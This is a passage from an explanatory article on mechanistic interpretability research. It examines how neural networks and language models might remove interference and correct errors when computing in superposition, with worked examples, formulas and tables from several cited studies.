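A model could reduce interference by erasing features it no longer needs, or strengthen the features it still needs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the hypothesis that some components do "memory management" by erasing features.

The broadest evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B weakens what is already in the residual stream, while the second half strengthens it. They inferred this from the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream, which turns positive at about the depth where the updates become much smaller relative to the stream.

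But this cosine describes the stream as a whole. Suppose the France and DNA features have perpendicular directions and both have strength 2. If a layer adds $(-1, 1)$, France falls to 1 and DNA rises to 3, yet the cosine between the layer's update and the stream is zero. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition complicates the interpretation, and that the measure misses new features when a layer also erases or strengthens old ones.

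In their post, Heimersheim and Turner speculate that old information fades by default as the residual stream grows, while a few circuits amplify information that much later layers use. At a growth rate of 4.5 percent per layer, such circuits would have to double a feature's strength about every 16 layers to keep the feature's share of the stream constant.

### What a threshold can remove

No linear readout can avoid interference when there are more features than dimensions, but a nonlinear one can remove small errors completely. The simplest method is to treat the France feature as present if its readout is above 0.5.

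This works less well when many features share the space. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.26, as with 50 active features in 768 dimensions. Then 2.5 percent of absent features cross the threshold, so a model that stores 10,000 features would have about 250 false detections alongside the 50 real ones. To get down to about one false detection, the model could have only about 14 active features, or it would need about 2,800 dimensions.

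A threshold also treats features as either on or off. A readout of 0.2 could be interference or a weak but real France feature, and a threshold of 0.5 discards it either way.

The required width also depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of stored features, with random directions and random sets of active features. They compare two standards:

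- The average number of wrong outputs per input goes to zero.
- The probability that every output is right goes to one.

The first standard implies the second, but not the other way around. For example, a network that makes five million errors on one text in a million and none on the others is almost always perfect, yet it averages five errors per text. Such concentrated failures are plausible because all ANDs that involve France use the same France readout. If that readout is badly off on one text, thousands of outputs can be wrong together.

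The stricter standard can require twice the width, but only when the logarithm of the number of active features is very small compared with that of the number of stored ones. With 50 active features out of 10,000, their formulas give these widths:

| | Average errors go to zero | All outputs probably right |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed halfway | about 10,500 | about 10,000 |
| Best threshold | about 8,200 | about 8,000 |

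At this size, adjusting the threshold matters more than the choice of standard. These formulas are exact only in the limit of very many features, and they give only the width of the vector that stores the features. They don't count the readout units, one for each of the 50 million ANDs.

Neither standard is a true worst case, because both use random inputs. Borobia and colleagues do consider worst cases, and in all 40 of their weight matrices, some feature stopped being reliably detectable with 4 to 40 fewer active features than when the directions were random.

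### An error-correction layer

In a deep network, one layer's readout errors become part of the next layer's input, so they can build up. If each layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 2.4 after five layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that extra layers can prevent this by reducing the errors in the representation.

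Their network is a stack of MLPs with $d$ neurons per layer and no attention or residual connections, so a feature survives a layer only if the layer writes it again. Features are binary, at most $s$ are active at once, and there can be up to about $d^{1.5}$ of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. A correction layer works in four steps:

1. It reads every feature along its current direction, which gives 0 or 1 plus an error.
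2. It connects each feature to about $\sqrt{d/s}$ randomly chosen neurons, with a weight of 1 or −1 at random. Each neuron adds up the signed readouts of its features.
3. Each neuron rounds its sum to an integer between −2 and 2.
4. The feature's pattern of 1s and −1s becomes its new direction, scaled to length 1.

A difference of two ReLUs is enough for rounding between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{round}(x) = 3\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)\big].$$

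This turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.85 into 1, and leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Any error below 1/3 disappears completely.

Rounding can fail if the combined interference at a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share a neuron and push its sum beyond 2. The second problem is rare, and a feature's readout averages over many neurons, so a few incorrectly rounded neurons have little effect on it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining error is about $\sqrt{s/d}$ for any original error within the allowed range.

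Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with layers that compute ANDs by the neuron-sharing method described earlier. A network of $2L$ layers can then carry out $L$ steps of logic on $m$ features with a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Among inputs with at most $s$ active features at every step, it gets all but a negligible fraction right. $L$ can grow as any fixed power of $m$, whereas without correction the error could grow exponentially with depth.

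The theorem applies only to sufficiently large networks, which may have to be very large. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 4$, each feature uses 50 neurons. If there are a million features, each neuron adds up the readouts of 5,000 of them. Each readout has an error of about 0.02, so the sum has an error of about 1.4, which is far too large to remove by rounding. Keeping the error below 1/3 at four standard deviations would allow only about 3,500 features, fewer than the number of neurons in the layer. A scheme that tolerates more incorrectly rounded neurons could handle more features.

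It is also unclear how far the assumptions hold in language models. Hänni and colleagues note that real features may take more than two values and that many may not be sparse. Rounding would erase the difference between a text that mentions France in passing and one about France, unless the model represented that difference with separate features.

### Storing features and computing them

A network can store far more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compare the number of neurons needed for $m$ output features, such as $m$ chosen ANDs:

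| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Store the features | Can be as few as order $\log m$ |
| Compute them, lower bound | At least order $\sqrt{m \log m}$ |
| Compute them, known construction | Order $\sqrt m\,\log m$ |

According to the lower bound, going from a million to a billion features would multiply the neurons needed by 1.5 for storage and by about 39 for computation. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features.

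The lower bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify what the network computes. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and has to compute 1,000 ANDs, each of any two inputs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the weights need about 19 bits to specify each AND, or 19,000 bits in total. At 8 bits per weight, a square weight matrix needs at least 49 rows and columns. This argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network is connected, and a version of it still holds if the network sometimes makes mistakes.

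The construction that nearly matches this bound assumes that only a fixed number of features are active. It makes no errors, so a deep network can repeat it without a separate correction step. The lower bound also applies to rearranging features in a prescribed order without computing anything new, a task that may be more relevant to features in a residual stream. Even this requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons if the same architecture has to be able to produce every order. Leaving features where they are requires no neurons, since the residual connection already does it.

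### Signs of error correction in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether trained models treat feature directions differently from other directions. Earlier researchers had found that small changes to a model's activations often have almost no effect on later layers. This is consistent with error correction, but the network could also be equally insensitive to small changes in every direction. If error correction is specific to features, a change along one feature should affect later layers more than an equally large change along a mixture of two, which looks more like interference.

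The researchers took the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how much this changed the stream at the second-to-last layer and recorded the angle at which the change crossed a threshold. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the two parts of a mixed push, each as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the mixtures that just reached the threshold with

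$$u^p + v^p = 1 .$$

If $p = 2$, only the total length of the push matters, so mixtures are as effective as pure directions. If $p$ is larger than 2, a mixture has to be pushed further. They compared six kinds of direction:

| Kind of direction | Average $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
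| Found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The first three kinds are candidates for features, and the others are controls. The result for paired prompts also held in five other models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the source of the texts. When they gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from 2.4 to 2.0.

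The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, $p = 2.4$ means that a push along an even mixture of them has to be only 6 percent longer than a push along either one to have the same effect. The true difference may be larger, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features only approximately. In a toy network that removes noise from known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

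Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain why $p = 2$ would not be enough. The response would depend on a matrix with at most $d$ independent directions of sensitivity, so it couldn't favour many more features than dimensions. But they acknowledge other explanations for a larger $p$. For example, the model may push unusual activations back towards the range it normally encounters, without correcting individual features. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high $p$ also found some that didn't behave like features.

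The study measured the combined response of nearly all layers, so it doesn't show which layers suppress the mixtures or whether any layer writes a feature again after interference has disturbed it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

A small trained network that computes in superposition would make such mechanisms easier to study. Bhagat and colleagues examined an apparent example, the network described earlier that applies a ReLU to 100 inputs with 50 neurons, and traced its advantage to linear mixing in the task. Because of its residual connection, the network was in effect learning $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs.

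Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and found that the loss function then determines whether the inputs share neurons. The network they trained on the fourth power of the error handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Simply ignoring half of the inputs gave a loss about 28 times as high as the network's. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had a similar effect.

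The exponent in the loss can change which errors a network does best to accept. If one network handles 50 inputs perfectly and misses the other 50 by 1, while another misses all 100 by 0.8, their mean squared errors are 0.5 and 0.64, so squared error favours ignoring half the inputs. Their mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.41, so the fourth-power loss favours sharing.

To test whether the few neurons an input uses identify it, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input to another input's neurons. The network's strongest output then always matched the second input. The network's outputs are also systematically too small. This reduces interference by limiting how much an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, but unlike rounding, it also weakens the signal.

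Borobia and colleagues saw a similar split in 400 small networks. Squared error produced directions with 19 to 32 times the minimum overlap, while fourth-power error produced directions with almost exactly the minimum overlap.

So the objection holds for the original network, but the modified one probably does compute in superposition. It has only one layer of neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper versions would learn anything like an error-correction layer. Language models also train on neither loss. Their loss grows only about linearly as a wrong logit becomes very large, so it lacks the steep penalty on large errors that produced this result.

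### What correction would do to a feature across layers

In a residual stream, a layer can correct a feature only by adding something to it. If France should have a strength of 0 or 1, a correcting layer adds the difference between the rounded readout and the actual one. This differs from amplification:

| Readout before the layer | Correct value | Correction adds | Amplification by 10% adds |
|---|---|---|---|
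| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

If later layers make corrections, they should therefore write repeatedly along the France direction, even on texts that aren't about France. Since these additions can be positive or negative, they could nearly cancel out over many texts, and a researcher who looks only at averages could miss them. If a model only compensates for dilution, the additions should be mostly positive and limited to texts about France.

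Both kinds of maintenance should matter most for features that the model uses many layers after writing them, while a feature that the next layer uses may need none. Correction should also be more common on tokens with many active features, because interference is larger there.

Neither kind requires the feature's direction to change. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues gives every feature a new random direction, but it has no residual connection to keep the old one. In a transformer, a clean copy in a new direction would leave the noisy original in the residual stream, where it would add to the interference unless another layer erased it. The drift that crosscoders measure could come from such copies or from MLPs that pass features on without cleaning them.
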